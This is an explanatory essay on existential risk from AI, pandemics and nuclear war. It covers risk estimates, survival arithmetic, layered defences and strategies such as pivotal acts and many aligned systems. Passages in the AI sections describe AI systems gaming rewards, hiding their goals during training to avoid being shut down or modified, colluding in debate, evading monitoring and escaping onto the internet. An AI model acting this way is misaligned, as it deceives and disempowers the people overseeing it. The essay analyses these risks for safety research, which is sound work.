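# How interventions can reduce existential risk from advanced technologies

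## What is a period of acute existential risk?

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of another permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. An acute risk period, which many writers call the time of perils, is a limited period in which existential risk is much higher than before or after. Some philosophers, economists and AI researchers believe that humanity entered such a period with the atomic bomb and is still in it. They worry about nuclear weapons, pathogens that people can now modify in laboratories, and most of all artificial intelligence (AI) that may come to exceed human ability. They disagree about what would end the period safely.

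### Basic terms

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) counts a risk as existential if it could bring Earth-originating intelligent life to an early end or cause the "permanent and drastic destruction" of its potential. A pandemic that killed everyone is the clearest example. Humanity will die out eventually, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so Greaves argues in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that the catastrophe lies in dying out too early. Bostrom's classification also covers outcomes that people survive, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, or a technologically mature civilisation with dismal flaws that nobody can ever correct. A world tyranny might therefore qualify if it could never fall, but not if it fell after a few generations.

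A global catastrophe is an event that kills millions of people or more but from which humanity may recover. Each study sets its own threshold. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* uses 5 billion deaths, more than any event in history has caused. A nuclear war that killed 5 billion people would meet this threshold, but it would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors rebuilt over the next thousand years.

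In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit asked his readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity and a nuclear war that kills 100 per cent. He thought most people would see the larger gap between peace and the first war, but he saw it between the two wars, because only the second ends human history. Bostrom estimates how many future lives extinction could prevent. If a billion people lived on Earth at any one time for another billion years, with lifespans of about a century, there would be 10<sup>16</sup> lives. This argument for preventing extinction depends on a moral premise that many people reject, that it would be an overwhelming loss if those future people never existed. Shulman and Thornley argue without this premise that the danger to people already alive justifies far more prevention than governments now fund.

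Existential security is a lasting condition in which total existential risk is very low. For example, a civilisation would have existential security if it permanently kept human-made risks as low as the natural risk of extinction. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that the risk of human extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, is below 1 in 870,000 per year.

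Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most cognitive work. For example, a single system that could keep a firm's accounts, write its software and plan its laboratory experiments as well as trained staff would qualify. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at almost every cognitive task. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) describes, among other prospects, a system able to devise cures for all diseases. The boundary between AGI and superintelligence is blurred, and Bostrom chooses not to specify it.

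Aligned AI pursues the goals it is meant to pursue. Shulman and Thornley describe an experiment in which this failed. Researchers trained a model to win a video game by reaching a coin at the right-hand end of the stage. When they moved the coin, the model still navigated the stage competently, but it went to the right instead of to the coin. AI that serves only its operators' aims is intent-aligned. This is a weaker property, because such a system could faithfully help a terrorist.

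### The idea of a temporary danger

The astronomer Carl Sagan coined the term "time of perils" in the 1990s. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022) quotes a passage in which Sagan imagines many planets where intelligent creatures discover science and, almost at once, the means to destroy themselves. Some of these civilisations "place limits on what may and what must not be done" and survive, while others perish. Parfit later made the related argument that the present is the "hinge of history", an unusually influential time.

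Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, wrote his book *The Precipice* (2020) about the idea of a period of acute existential risk. He dates the start of the period to the atomic age, when "the threat to humanity from within exceeded the threats from the natural world" (quoted in AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance*, 2020).

The phrase "acute risk period" has a narrower origin in a fundraising post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that works on AI alignment. MIRI (2017) reasoned that if AGI carries a significant chance of existential catastrophe within a few decades, people will have to respond under time pressure, and would then make irreversible decisions about the long-term future badly. It concluded that humanity should first end the acute danger and leave those decisions for a stable period afterwards. MIRI expected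 AGI itself to provide the means of ending the danger.

The two phrases cover different lengths of time. Thorstad defines the time of perils hypothesis as the view that risk will stay high for several centuries and then drop to a low level if humanity survives, whereas MIRI had a period of decades in mind.

Some arithmetic explains why the word "temporary" carries so much weight. The hazard rate is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given survival so far. Suppose that it stayed at one in six per century. The chance of surviving *n* centuries would then be (5/6)<sup>*n*</sup>, or about 40% for five centuries, 16% for ten and roughly one in 9,000 for fifty. If the rate fell to almost nothing after two centuries, the chance of a very long future would be close to 69%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner state the general rule. With a hazard rate δ<sub>t</sub> at each time *t*, the probability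 of surviving indefinitely is

S<sub>∞</sub> = exp(−∫<sub>0</sub><sup>∞</sup> δ<sub>t</sub> dt),

which is above zero only if the total under the curve is finite. The hazard rate has to keep falling towards zero, and fast enough. Anyone who thinks that risk is high today and still hopes for a long future is therefore committed to a time of perils of some kind. This is no evidence that the drop will come, and Thorstad himself argues that it probably will not.

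### Risks that accumulate and risks of transition

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes "state risks", which come from being in a vulnerable condition, from "step risks", which come from passing through a change. Ord and others call step risks "transition risks". EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* uses an asteroid collision as an example of a state risk. Unless someone learns to deflect the asteroid, a collision by 2030 is more likely than a collision by 2029 because there is one more year in which it can happen.

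The risk of nuclear war accumulates in the same way. Shulman and Thornley report an aggregate of estimates by experts and superforecasters (generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) that puts the risk of a nuclear war between the United States and Russia at 0.38% per year. If that rate held constant, the chance of such a war would be 3.7% over ten years and 17% over fifty. The cumulative risk grows as long as the weapons remain in place, even if nothing new happens.

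The first superintelligence is the standard example of a transition risk. The danger depends on whether its builders manage to align it, and most of it comes in a short period around the launch. Waiting ten years does not in itself change how dangerous the launch is, but it may give researchers time to make it safer. Meanwhile, other risks continue to accumulate. Bostrom (2026) compares the situation to severe heart disease. Without surgery, the patient faces a small daily risk of death that adds up over time. Surgery concentrates a large risk in one day but, if it succeeds, removes most of the remaining risk.

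It is unclear how far the comparison holds. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) draws cumulative risk as a curve that jumps when the first superintelligence appears and then probably goes flat, either because the catastrophe has occurred or because the AI can prevent all future ones. The research organisation Rethink Priorities lists several outcomes in between, including a world that AI makes richer but not safer, and one in which aligned AI speeds up other dangerous technologies such as bioengineering. Bostrom concedes that there may be no single launch, only a series of gradual advances and deployments.

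State risks and step risks do not correspond exactly to natural and man-made risks. The EA Forum entry suggests that most existential risk must come from transitions, since natural risks tend to be state risks and man-made ones tend to be step risks. But nuclear war is man-made, and its risk accumulates over time. Engineered pathogens have features of both kinds, because a new technique can create a danger suddenly, and once many people can use it, one of them may do so in any later year.

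### How each technology could cause an existential catastrophe

In the case of AI, the argument starts with training. Developers reward some outputs over others, and have often found that a system earns the reward in ways they did not intend. Shulman and Thornley recount that one program paused Tetris forever to avoid losing. A much more capable system might likewise end up with a goal that its developers did not choose. Being switched off or modified would interfere with almost any goal, so the system would have reason to perform well in training and conceal its goal. It could keep this up until AI systems were collectively strong enough to defeat any human response. The result would be an existential catastrophe even if people survived, provided they lost control permanently.

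Most AI failures would be much less severe than this. If operators can still shut a system down, the damage may be grave, but humanity remains in charge. Rethink Priorities notes that deployed systems might be only slightly misaligned, or might resemble a powerful state that has its own interests but never outcompetes the rest of the world.

The worry about pathogens is that one could be engineered to be both very contagious and very deadly, a combination that is rare in nature. COVID-19 reached almost every community on Earth, and rabies and septicemic plague kill nearly everyone who goes untreated. Shulman and Thornley see no strong reason why an engineered disease could not combine these properties. It could get out through a laboratory accident, a state weapons programme or a terrorist attack. To be existential, though, it would have to kill everyone, or leave so few survivors in such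 poor conditions that civilisation never recovered. Even the 1918 influenza is barely visible on Bostrom's graph of world population. Participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophes gave median estimates of 10% for an engineered pandemic that kills at least a billion people this century and 2% for one that causes extinction.

Most deaths from a nuclear war would be indirect. Smoke from burning cities could block sunlight for years and lower temperature and rainfall enough to destroy most crops. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate of 5.5 billion expected famine deaths from a war between the United States and Russia. Shulman's own figure is lower but still in the billions, and some scientists doubt that the climatic effects would be so severe. Even 5.5 billion deaths would leave more than two billion people alive, and the war would count as existential only if their descendants never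 rebuilt.

War between great powers could also raise existential risk indirectly, since governments at war may take chances with AI or biological weapons that they would avoid in peacetime. Ord calls this kind of condition a risk factor, meaning that it raises existential risk without itself being the final cause. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) uses the term in the same way.

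### How large is the risk?

Later authors most often quote Ord's estimates in *The Precipice*. He puts the total chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six. He estimates the chance from AI at about 10%, multiplying a 50% chance of human-level AGI within the century by a 20% chance of existential catastrophe if it arrives. His estimates are about 3% for engineered pandemics and about 0.1% for nuclear war. Unforeseen man-made dangers make up much of the remainder, at about 3%. The total is more than a thousand times the estimate above for natural causes, which is less than 1 in 8,700 per century.

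These figures are Ord's own judgements, and he asks readers not to take them as objective or precise. He writes that "their purpose is to show the right order of magnitude" (quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*). Other estimates vary a good deal, partly because they answer different questions. The table draws on Shulman and Thornley's survey of estimates. In it, Carlsmith is the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, and Metaculus is an online forecasting community.

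| Source of risk | Existential catastrophe | Large disaster of the same type |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Ord: 10% in 100 years. Carlsmith (2021): over 10% by 2070. Median machine learning researcher (2022): 5% | No comparable figure |
| Engineered pandemics | Ord: 3% in 100 years. Conference survey (2008): 2% by 2100, extinction only | Conference survey: 10% by 2100 for a billion deaths. Metaculus (2025): 7.6% by 2100 for a fall of a tenth in world population |
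| Nuclear war | Ord: 0.1% in 100 years | Ord: 5% in 100 years for full-scale war. Metaculus (2025): 11% before 2070 for thermonuclear war |

Ord's estimates for nuclear war differ by a factor of fifty between the two columns, so a figure from the right-hand column is a poor guide to the risk of extinction. Participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament also rated extinction from AI as far less likely than a catastrophe from AI.

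The Metaculus figures are among the newest available, but they concern only global catastrophe. Forecasters gave a 33% chance that the world population will fall by at least 10% within some five-year period before 2100, and a 23% chance that, if it does, an engineered pathogen will be the cause. The 7.6% is the product of the two. Shulman and Thornley put existential risk from AI close to Ord's figure. At the high end, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, argues that superintelligence would almost certainly doom humanity. Bostrom (2026) treats the probability as unknown and runs his calculations over a wide range of values. Recent estimates have not converged, and there is no track record to show whose are better.

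### What would lower it?

People who accept that the danger is real and temporary give different accounts of how it ends. In 2017, MIRI thought it would most likely end with a careful project using an aligned AGI of limited powers to develop some risk-reducing technology. Bostrom (2026) expects that an aligned superintelligence could help avert wars and counter new bioweapons.

Others focus first on the people and institutions that make the decisions. In Sagan's account, the civilisations that survive do so because they set limits on themselves. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom called for collective wisdom, foresight about technology and the ability to mobilise a strong global response. On this view, an aligned AI controlled by reckless governments would solve little, and competent governments might choose to delay the most dangerous steps until they knew how to take them safely.

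A third group would work on each danger directly. Shulman and Thornley recommend better protective equipment, prototype vaccines for the virus families most likely to cause pandemics, safer laboratories and better methods for tracing an engineered pathogen to its makers. These measures don't require AGI or a reformed world order, but they do little about misaligned AI, which accounts for more than half of the total risk in Ord's estimates. How much weight each approach deserves depends on how soon superintelligence arrives, how much of the danger lies in the transition to it, and whether a safe superintelligence would remove the other risks.

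## In what ways can an action lower existential risk?

An action can lower existential risk in five ways. It can lower a hazard rate, lower a transition risk, shorten the time people are exposed, limit a disaster once it starts, or help the survivors recover.

A treaty that takes nuclear missiles off high alert lowers a hazard rate, because it makes accidental war less likely each year it is in force. Research that makes the first superintelligence more likely to be aligned lowers a transition risk. Building an aligned AI sooner would shorten the exposed period if the AI could then remove the danger from nuclear weapons and pathogens. A stockpile of good masks might keep an outbreak from becoming a global pandemic. Stores of food and seed might let the survivors of a nuclear war rebuild.

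### A formula for survival

A simple formula shows how the levers combine:

survival = (1 − transition risk) × (1 − yearly hazard)<sup>years</sup>

"Survival" here means getting through the whole period without an existential catastrophe. The transition risk counts once, while the yearly hazard counts every year. The formula has no separate terms for limiting disasters or helping survivors, because both reduce the share of disasters that become existential and so lower one of the two risks already included.

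Suppose, for illustration, that the transition to superintelligence carries a 10% risk, that everything else adds a risk of 0.1% per year, and that the dangerous period lasts 30 years. The chance of survival is 0.9 × 0.999<sup>30</sup>, or 87.3%, so the total risk is 12.7%. The table shows the effect of halving each of the three assumed numbers in turn.

| Change | AI transition risk | Yearly hazard | Years | Total risk |
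|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0.1% | 30 | 12.7% |
| Halve the AI risk | 5% | 0.1% | 30 | 7.8% |
| Halve the yearly hazard | 10% | 0.05% | 30 | 11.3% |
| Halve the period | 10% | 0.1% | 15 | 11.3% |

Work on AI lowers total risk much more, mainly because most of the risk in the example comes from AI. A yearly hazard of 0.1% adds up to only about 3% over 30 years, so halving it removes at most about 1.5 percentage points. If the yearly hazard were above about 0.36%, halving it would lower total risk more than halving the AI risk would.

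The ranking also depends on what each halving costs. In the example, cutting the AI risk by one-seventh, from 10% to 8.6%, is worth as much as halving all the other hazards. If the money needed to halve the other hazards would cut the AI risk by only one-tenth, it would be better spent on the other hazards.

A third assumption is that the danger ends after 30 years. If the yearly hazard continued at the same rate for 300 years, the total risk would be 33.3%. Halving the AI risk would then reduce the total to 29.6%, and halving the yearly hazard would reduce it to 22.5%. Expecting aligned AI to end the danger is therefore a reason to prioritize reducing AI risk.

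The formula also treats the levers as separate, but in practice pulling one often affects the others. For example, building superintelligence sooner shortens the exposed period but leaves researchers less time to make it safe, so the case for or against delay needs a separate calculation.

### Three layers of defence

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) describes three layers of defence, which apply at successive stages of a disaster. Prevention stops a catastrophe from happening. Response stops it from growing into a global catastrophe. Resilience stops a global catastrophe from killing everyone, either at once or by leaving survivors who cannot sustain themselves in the long run.

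One example is a terrorist group that releases an engineered virus. Prevention fails if the group makes and releases it. Response fails if the virus spreads faster than health authorities can contain it, which is more likely if people carry it for a long time before they fall ill. Resilience fails only if the virus also infects people who are very hard to reach, such as submarine crews, isolated peoples and anyone in a disaster shelter.

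The probability of extinction is the product of three numbers:

p = c × g × e

Here *c* is the chance that the catastrophe occurs, *g* is the chance that it becomes global if it occurs, and *e* is the chance that it causes extinction if it becomes global. Suppose *c* is 2% in a given year, *g* is 25% and *e* is 20%. Then *p* is 0.1%, the same as the yearly hazard in the earlier example. Halving any one of the three reduces *p* to 0.05%.

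Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that planners should compare relative changes and ask which of the three numbers they can halve the most times. Absolute changes are misleading because, in this example, taking one percentage point off *c* halves the risk, while taking one point off *g* lowers it by only 4%.

Under this rule, some layers can still deserve more effort than others. If a large asteroid hits the Earth, the damage is global almost immediately, so *g* is close to 100% and hard to reduce. It makes more sense to look for asteroids and deflect them, and to secure food production in case that fails. Where all three layers have a fair chance of working, the cheapest improvements in each tend to run out, so a large enough budget should be split among all three, though a small one may be better spent on a single layer.

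Resilience against one disaster may be of little use against another. *No Place to Hide?* examined which regions could best withstand nuclear war, pandemics, volcanic eruptions and several other global disasters, and found none that is resilient to all of them. Australia did well across the widest range, but it would still need continued trade and international cooperation. Isolation, self-sufficiency in food, good government and decentralised systems all help, though many of these conflict with one another.

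A hostile superintelligence would be particularly hard to defend against with the later layers. Shelters and remote islands protect people from a virus because a virus doesn't seek them out. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that an agent trying to reach everyone could anticipate the survivors' plans and counter them. This is one reason so much work on AI risk concentrates on prevention.

### When the layers fail together

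Multiplying the individual failure probabilities of the three layers gives the probability that all of them fail only if the failures are independent. They may not be, because a single cause can weaken all three layers at once.

Suppose cooperation between governments breaks down in one year out of ten. Inspectors stop visiting laboratories, countries stop sharing data about outbreaks, and trade in food and medicine collapses. In the invented figures below, each layer's average failure rate is the same as above.

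| | Prevention fails | Response fails | Resilience fails | All three fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year | 1% | 20% | 15% | 0.03% |
| Year of breakdown | 11% | 70% | 65% | 5.0% |
| Average over ten years | 2% | 25% | 20% | 0.53% |

Multiplying the three averages gives 0.1%, but the true figure is more than five times as high. Most outbreaks in this example happen in years of breakdown, when the response is also weak. Given an outbreak, the chance that it becomes global is therefore about 48%, rather than the average of 25%, and the chance that a global outbreak causes extinction is about 56%, rather than 20%. The formula p = c × g × e still holds, because *g* and *e* are these conditional probabilities.

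Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, illustrate how correlated failures make multiple safeguards less effective. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time, all ten fail together one time in ten billion when the failures are independent, but 10% of the time when they are perfectly correlated. In the correlated case, nine of the ten safeguards add no protection.

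They then asked which conditions would make each of seven AI alignment techniques fail. They found that three techniques that take few resources to use with current systems share almost all their weaknesses. In the first, human raters reward good answers; in the second, an AI does the rating; and in the third, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger system. All three could fail if a system learned early in training to hide its real goals, or if judging an answer were no easier than producing it.

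Other techniques, such as debate and representation engineering, may complement each other better. Debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, could expose a system that conceals its goals, but it fails if the two systems collude. Representation engineering, which reads and alters a model's internal activity, is not vulnerable to collusion, though a deceptive system might be able to evade it. Dung and Mai reached these judgements by theoretical analysis and call them highly uncertain. Nobody has measured how often these techniques fail together in a system capable of causing a catastrophe.

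Engineers face similar problems with systems that they understand far better. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) includes common-cause failures among the reasons that separate limits on a few variables cannot guarantee safety at a particle accelerator. In 2008, an electrical fault at the Large Hadron Collider released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel, at a rate well above the worst case that an earlier risk analysis had considered credible. Estimates of how defences against extinction would perform have been tested much less.

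### Acting on a hazard or on a risk factor

Some actions address a particular hazard directly, such as deflecting an asteroid or vaccinating against a disease. Other actions address a risk factor. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of a regional war, which can weaken defences against many hazards by hindering global cooperation.

The deadliest accident in the history of aviation shows how an event can cause a disaster solely by disabling a defence. Two planes collided on a runway at an airport congested with flights diverted because of a terrorist attack at another airport. The congestion prevented planes from using separate routes for taxiing and take-off, which would normally have prevented a collision.

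Reducing a risk factor can be very effective if that factor affects several layers. In the invented example above, years of breakdown account for about 95% of the risk. Halving their frequency would lower the yearly risk from 0.53% to 0.28%, almost as much as halving one layer's failure rate in every year. Preventing breakdowns altogether would lower the yearly risk to 0.03%.

However, these effects are hard to measure. An engineer can test whether a filter removes a virus from the air, but it is much harder to find out how much better relations between two governments would reduce the chance of extinction, especially when the benefit may come decades later. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave open whether extra effort should go to specific risks, groups of risks or underlying risk factors.

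### Why preventing catastrophes may not cut existential risk in proportion

Most of the catastrophes that a policy prevents might have been recoverable anyway. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate the relevant probabilities in an equation that they wrote for AI but that applies equally to other hazards. In words:

existential risk = (chance of a catastrophe × chance of permanent loss if it happens) + chance of permanent loss without a catastrophe

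Suppose there is a 20% chance of a global catastrophe this century. Of this, 18 percentage points come from milder events that lead to permanent loss 1% of the time. The other two points come from extreme events that lead to permanent loss half the time. The existential risk from catastrophes is then 1.18%.

Halving the chance of the milder events lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 20% to 11%, but existential risk only to 1.09%. Halving the chance of the extreme events lowers the chance of a catastrophe only to 19%, but existential risk to 0.68%. A government that wanted to save as many lives as possible this century might well choose the first policy, while someone concerned only with existential risk would choose the second.

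After the first policy, a higher share of the remaining catastrophes would be extreme, so the chance of permanent loss given a catastrophe would rise from 5.9% to 9.9%. Someone who looked only at that number would wrongly think the policy had made things worse. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore recommend comparing the combined risk.

The last term in the equation covers outcomes that could happen even if every catastrophe were prevented. For example, people might gradually hand over important decisions to AI systems until they had no realistic way to take them back.

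However, a recoverable catastrophe may leave humanity less able to deal with the next one. The review *Extinction of the human species* (2025) finds it unclear how plausible nuclear war and pandemics are as causes of extinction, but argues that preventing them would leave civilisation with more resources and better coordination for threats that could cause extinction. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues similarly count global catastrophes as risk factors, because two in quick succession might cause extinction even if neither would alone. If these effects are large, my invented 1% for milder events would be too low, but nobody has good data on their size.

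### How real proposals combine the levers

Few proposals for reducing risk use only one lever. In *What would actually reduce AI risk* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd set out eleven priorities, looking for measures that people with different views of AI could support. The table below arranges them by lever, which Todd did not do, and some of the placements are debatable.

| Todd's priority | Main lever | Other effects |
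|---|---|---|
| 1. Speed up research on alignment and control | Lower transition risk | Control methods could limit the harm from a misaligned system |
| 2. Reveal what AI can do, through outside testing and tracking of computing power | Lower transition risk | Gives earlier warning of a disaster |
| 3. Agree on red lines and emergency plans, including an off-switch | Limit a disaster | Lowers transition risk if developers stop in time |
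| 4. Prepare for an international slowdown | Lower transition risk | Lengthens exposure to other hazards |
| 5. Keep a balance of power and share the benefits of AI | Lower transition risk | Lowers the hazard of a pre-emptive war |
| 6. Protect AI laboratories against theft | Lower a hazard rate | Makes it harder for an AI to escape, and gives more time for safety work |
| 7. Defend against engineered pandemics | Limit a disaster | Keeps essential services running, which helps recovery |
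| 8. Prepare for problems after AGI | Lower transition risk | Could lower later hazards |
| 9. Use AI to help with all of these | Depends on the task | Speeds up the response |
| 10. Inform and train more people | None directly | Adds people to the other priorities |
| 11. Improve the list | None directly | Moves effort to where it does more good |

A proposal's name does not always reflect how it works. Todd writes of eliminating the worst pandemic risks, but most of his measures take effect after a pathogen has started spreading. Laboratories would sequence the genetic material in wastewater and flag anything growing exponentially. Essential workers would receive protective equipment from stockpiles, and cleaner indoor air would slow transmission until a vaccine was ready.

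The slowdown has two opposing effects on existential risk, but Todd thinks even one extra year could reduce the risk significantly if it came just as AI began to speed up its own development. He does not claim to know that a complete and indefinite pause would be feasible or desirable.

An off-switch may be less useful than it sounds. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that operators can often stop a model that runs on known hardware. But operators may be unable to stop a process that runs across many companies and countries, and they may not want to if hospitals or power grids depend on it. Shutting a system down also would not undo what it had already done. An off-switch therefore works best alongside early detection and tested backup systems.

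None of the eleven priorities is mainly about recovering from a collapse or shortening the exposed period. This isn't surprising in a list about AI, where recovery from the worst outcomes may be impossible. A list about nuclear war would probably give far more attention to food and reconstruction. Todd warns that each of his interventions has drawbacks and could make matters worse, so the table gives the intended direction of each one's effect but doesn't estimate its size.

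### An earlier approach: fault trees

Engineers use fault trees to work out how a complex system, such as a nuclear power plant, might fail. The unwanted outcome goes at the top, and the events that could produce it branch out below. An AND gate means all the events below it must happen, while an OR gate means any one is enough.

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, applied this method to an AI that improves itself until it can overpower humanity. In their tree, a catastrophe requires six conditions:

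- It is possible for an AI to become superintelligent by improving itself.
- People build an AI that can start the process.
- Attempts to contain it fail.
- Attempts to give it safe goals fail.
- It does not develop safe goals by itself.
- Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

This kind of catastrophe requires all six conditions (an AND relation), so reliably blocking any one of them would prevent it. Many of the gates lower in the tree are ORs, where any one fault is enough to cause failure, so fixing one still leaves the others. For example, an attempt to give the AI safe goals could fail because the theory was wrong, because programmers made a coding mistake, or because a rival interfered.

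Barrett and Baum attached five interventions to the tree: setting up boards to review risky research, encouraging safety research, enhancing human abilities, confining the AI, and using some AIs to restrain others. This is more specific than the three layers of defence because it shows exactly which step each intervention is meant to affect. But the tree covers only one hazard, and it ends at the catastrophe, so it leaves out recovery.

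They assigned no probabilities, and in places they did not know which gate to use. For instance, it was unclear whether an AI would need safety measures both before and during its self-improvement, or whether either set would be enough. Suppose each set fails 10% of the time, independently of the other. The AI then ends up with unsafe goals 1% of the time if either set is enough, and 19% of the time if it needs both. Uncertainty about the structure of the problem can therefore matter more than uncertainty about the individual numbers.

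The model also reflects the concerns of its time, leaving out terrorists who misuse an obedient AI and companies that deploy unsafe systems because they fear losing a race. For the sake of the analysis, Barrett and Baum also assumed that humanity losing control over its destiny is not in itself a catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki include both threats and count a permanent loss of control as an existential outcome, but they assign no probabilities either.

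## How could aligned powerful AI end the danger?

In 2017, MIRI worked backward from a good long-run future, as a fault tree works backward from a disaster to its causes. It asked what would most likely have happened just before humanity reached that future, then what would have happened before that, and so on until it came to something people could do now.

### MIRI's 2017 argument

In the last step of the chain, humanity works out what the best long-run future would be and brings it about. Hasty choices about that future could be catastrophic, so people would first need a stable period to develop better judgement and perhaps solve alignment for fully autonomous AGI. That period could begin only after the acute risk had ended.

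MIRI thought that ending the acute risk would take some new technology. It did not name specific technologies but thought several might be enough. It expected AGI to arrive before any of them, so it thought the most likely way to get the technology in time was to have AGI develop it. The AGI would carry out a fairly small set of science and engineering tasks chosen by its developers, and would not have to govern the world or settle moral questions.

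Only an unusual project could build such a system safely, because it would need a long enough lead over its rivals to spend substantial time on safety, as well as tight security, ample resources and trustworthy leaders. In the discussion under *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI explained that "trustworthy" meant that everyone in command would understand how dangerous the work was, and that non-technical managers would not object if the technical leaders had to delete the code or abandon the project.

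The developers would also have to understand their system well enough to say which problems each part was working on and how the parts interacted. MIRI compared this to secure software, whose designers can explain simply why it has no unforeseen weaknesses. It did not expect that developers could align most kinds of AGI after building them without a delay of several years. Researchers would therefore have to steer from the beginning towards designs that were easy to understand, which was the step MIRI's own research addressed. MIRI did not believe that any existing project met all its conditions.

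Bensinger described the chain as the least surprising route to a good outcome, if there is one, in reply to some readers who took it for MIRI's own plan to build AGI. The most likely route to success can still be unlikely. If humanity had a 20% chance of a good future, and half of that chance depended on a careful AGI project, there would be a 10% chance that such a project succeeded.

### What "minimal aligned AGI" means

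MIRI called the system at the centre of this argument a "minimal aligned AGI", meaning one with no more capability than it needs to end the acute risk period. Each further capability is another thing to align and another place where something can go wrong. MIRI also meant that developers should make alignment their top priority and over-engineer the system for safety. Some people misread the term as "minimally aligned AGI" and thought MIRI was telling developers to do the least possible work on alignment and then deploy.

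Bensinger adds that developers should work carefully even on a weak system, because it might turn out much smarter than they intended. A good design should still work in that case, or at least fail safely. For example, developers might keep a system from seizing other people's computers by giving it too little hardware to succeed, but this would stop working if the system found a more efficient method. It would be safer to build a system that never looks for ways to seize computers.

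### One project performs a pivotal act

A pivotal act is a single deliberate action, usually imagined as done with AI, that ends the acute risk period. In the best-known example, from Yudkowsky, an AGI burns all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI. He later said he chose it to be frank about how frightening such acts are.

Supporters of a pivotal act usually argue that AGI could cause human extinction unless its developers align it extremely carefully, and that if other groups carry on after the first group builds an aligned AGI, one of them will eventually build an unsafe one. They conclude that the first group should use its AGI to stop all the others.

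In a passage that AI researcher Andrew Critch quotes in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Yudkowsky argues that any system able to prevent every other AGI project would be too powerful for its limits alone to make it safe. Even what MIRI calls a "minimal" AGI would therefore be very dangerous if badly aligned, so its developers would have to align it well before using it. They would also need to be ahead of everyone else and able to hold that much power without abusing it. And they would have to stop AGI projects in every country that had them, including countries whose armed forces would resist.

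Critch accepts both premises, except that in his version "the world" rather than the first group allows the others to carry on. He rejects the conclusion. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), he points out that a company need not stop its rivals by itself. It will probably develop other surprising capabilities on the way to AGI. It can demonstrate these to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger, and they can help bring in regulation.

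Critch also thinks that a company's plan to disable its competitors by force does harm years before the company acts on it. The company has to hire people who are comfortable with the plan, and competitors hear of it when staff change jobs. The competitors then have reason to fear for their property and even their physical safety, so they take more risks to reach AGI first. Inside the company, colleagues grow to distrust each other, and once they have a powerful system, they feel pressure to use it before anyone can stop them. These are his predictions, and he cites no company that has gone through this.

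He objects to AGI developers doing the job. He agrees that humanity should have equipment for destroying computer hardware in an emergency, such as a dangerous AGI escaping onto the internet.

One reply to Critch's essay is that people who favour pivotal acts have usually given up on persuading governments, and that telling them this is the United Nations' job does no good if the United Nations will not listen. On this view, Critch is simply more optimistic about institutions than they are and has not found a fallacy in their argument. Other critics complain that he lists the drawbacks of acting alone without showing that joint action by all the major governments would be easier.

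Critch had suggested that many states and companies could, for example, jointly build a much more secure internet, with a network of devices that shut down any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. Yudkowsky replied by asking who would control the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused to take part. Sharing the work among many institutions might well alarm rival laboratories less, but if no country may opt out, somebody still has to coerce the countries that refuse.

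### Many aligned systems strengthen society's defences

One can also doubt a premise that Critch grants, since a safe first AGI might protect people from later unsafe ones without preventing anyone from building them. A commenter on his essay suggested that such an AGI could deploy vaccines against new viruses, deter attacks by threatening to shut down the attacker, and help rivals reach compromises.

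Holden Karnofsky's *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction* describes a version of this with many participants. Developers first learn how to make roughly human-level AI safe. Careful companies and governments then use such systems to improve alignment methods, assess threats and enforce safety standards, until they outnumber the careless ones and can slow or stop them. A small early lead could grow because each safe system helps with the next round of work. Karnofsky discloses that his wife is a co-founder and the president of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

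Joseph Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* (2025) lists tasks that aligned systems could take on. These systems could fix weaknesses in software, and perhaps prove mathematically that important code is secure, so that a rogue AI could break into fewer computers. They could also look for signs of rogue AI activity, detect attempts to manipulate people, and speed up development of diagnostic tests and vaccines. Carlsmith calls the combined effect a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts" because no single step has to be dramatic.

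For this to work, alignment must be easy enough for most developers to adopt, and the defences must be in place before a dangerous system attacks. Defence must also be feasible. Suppose each attack by a misaligned system has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of a hundred independent attacks succeeds is then 63%. If the defenders reduce the chance per attack to 0.1%, the chance over a hundred attacks is still nearly 10%. Aligned systems could outnumber misaligned ones many times over and still lose if attacking is much easier than defending. Karnofsky considers this plausible but does not think it should be the default guess.

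His version also involves force. He imagines the United States imposing safety standards on other countries through sanctions, cyberwarfare or something more drastic. The main difference from a pivotal act is that a government would do this openly, with help from many others, instead of a company doing it alone.

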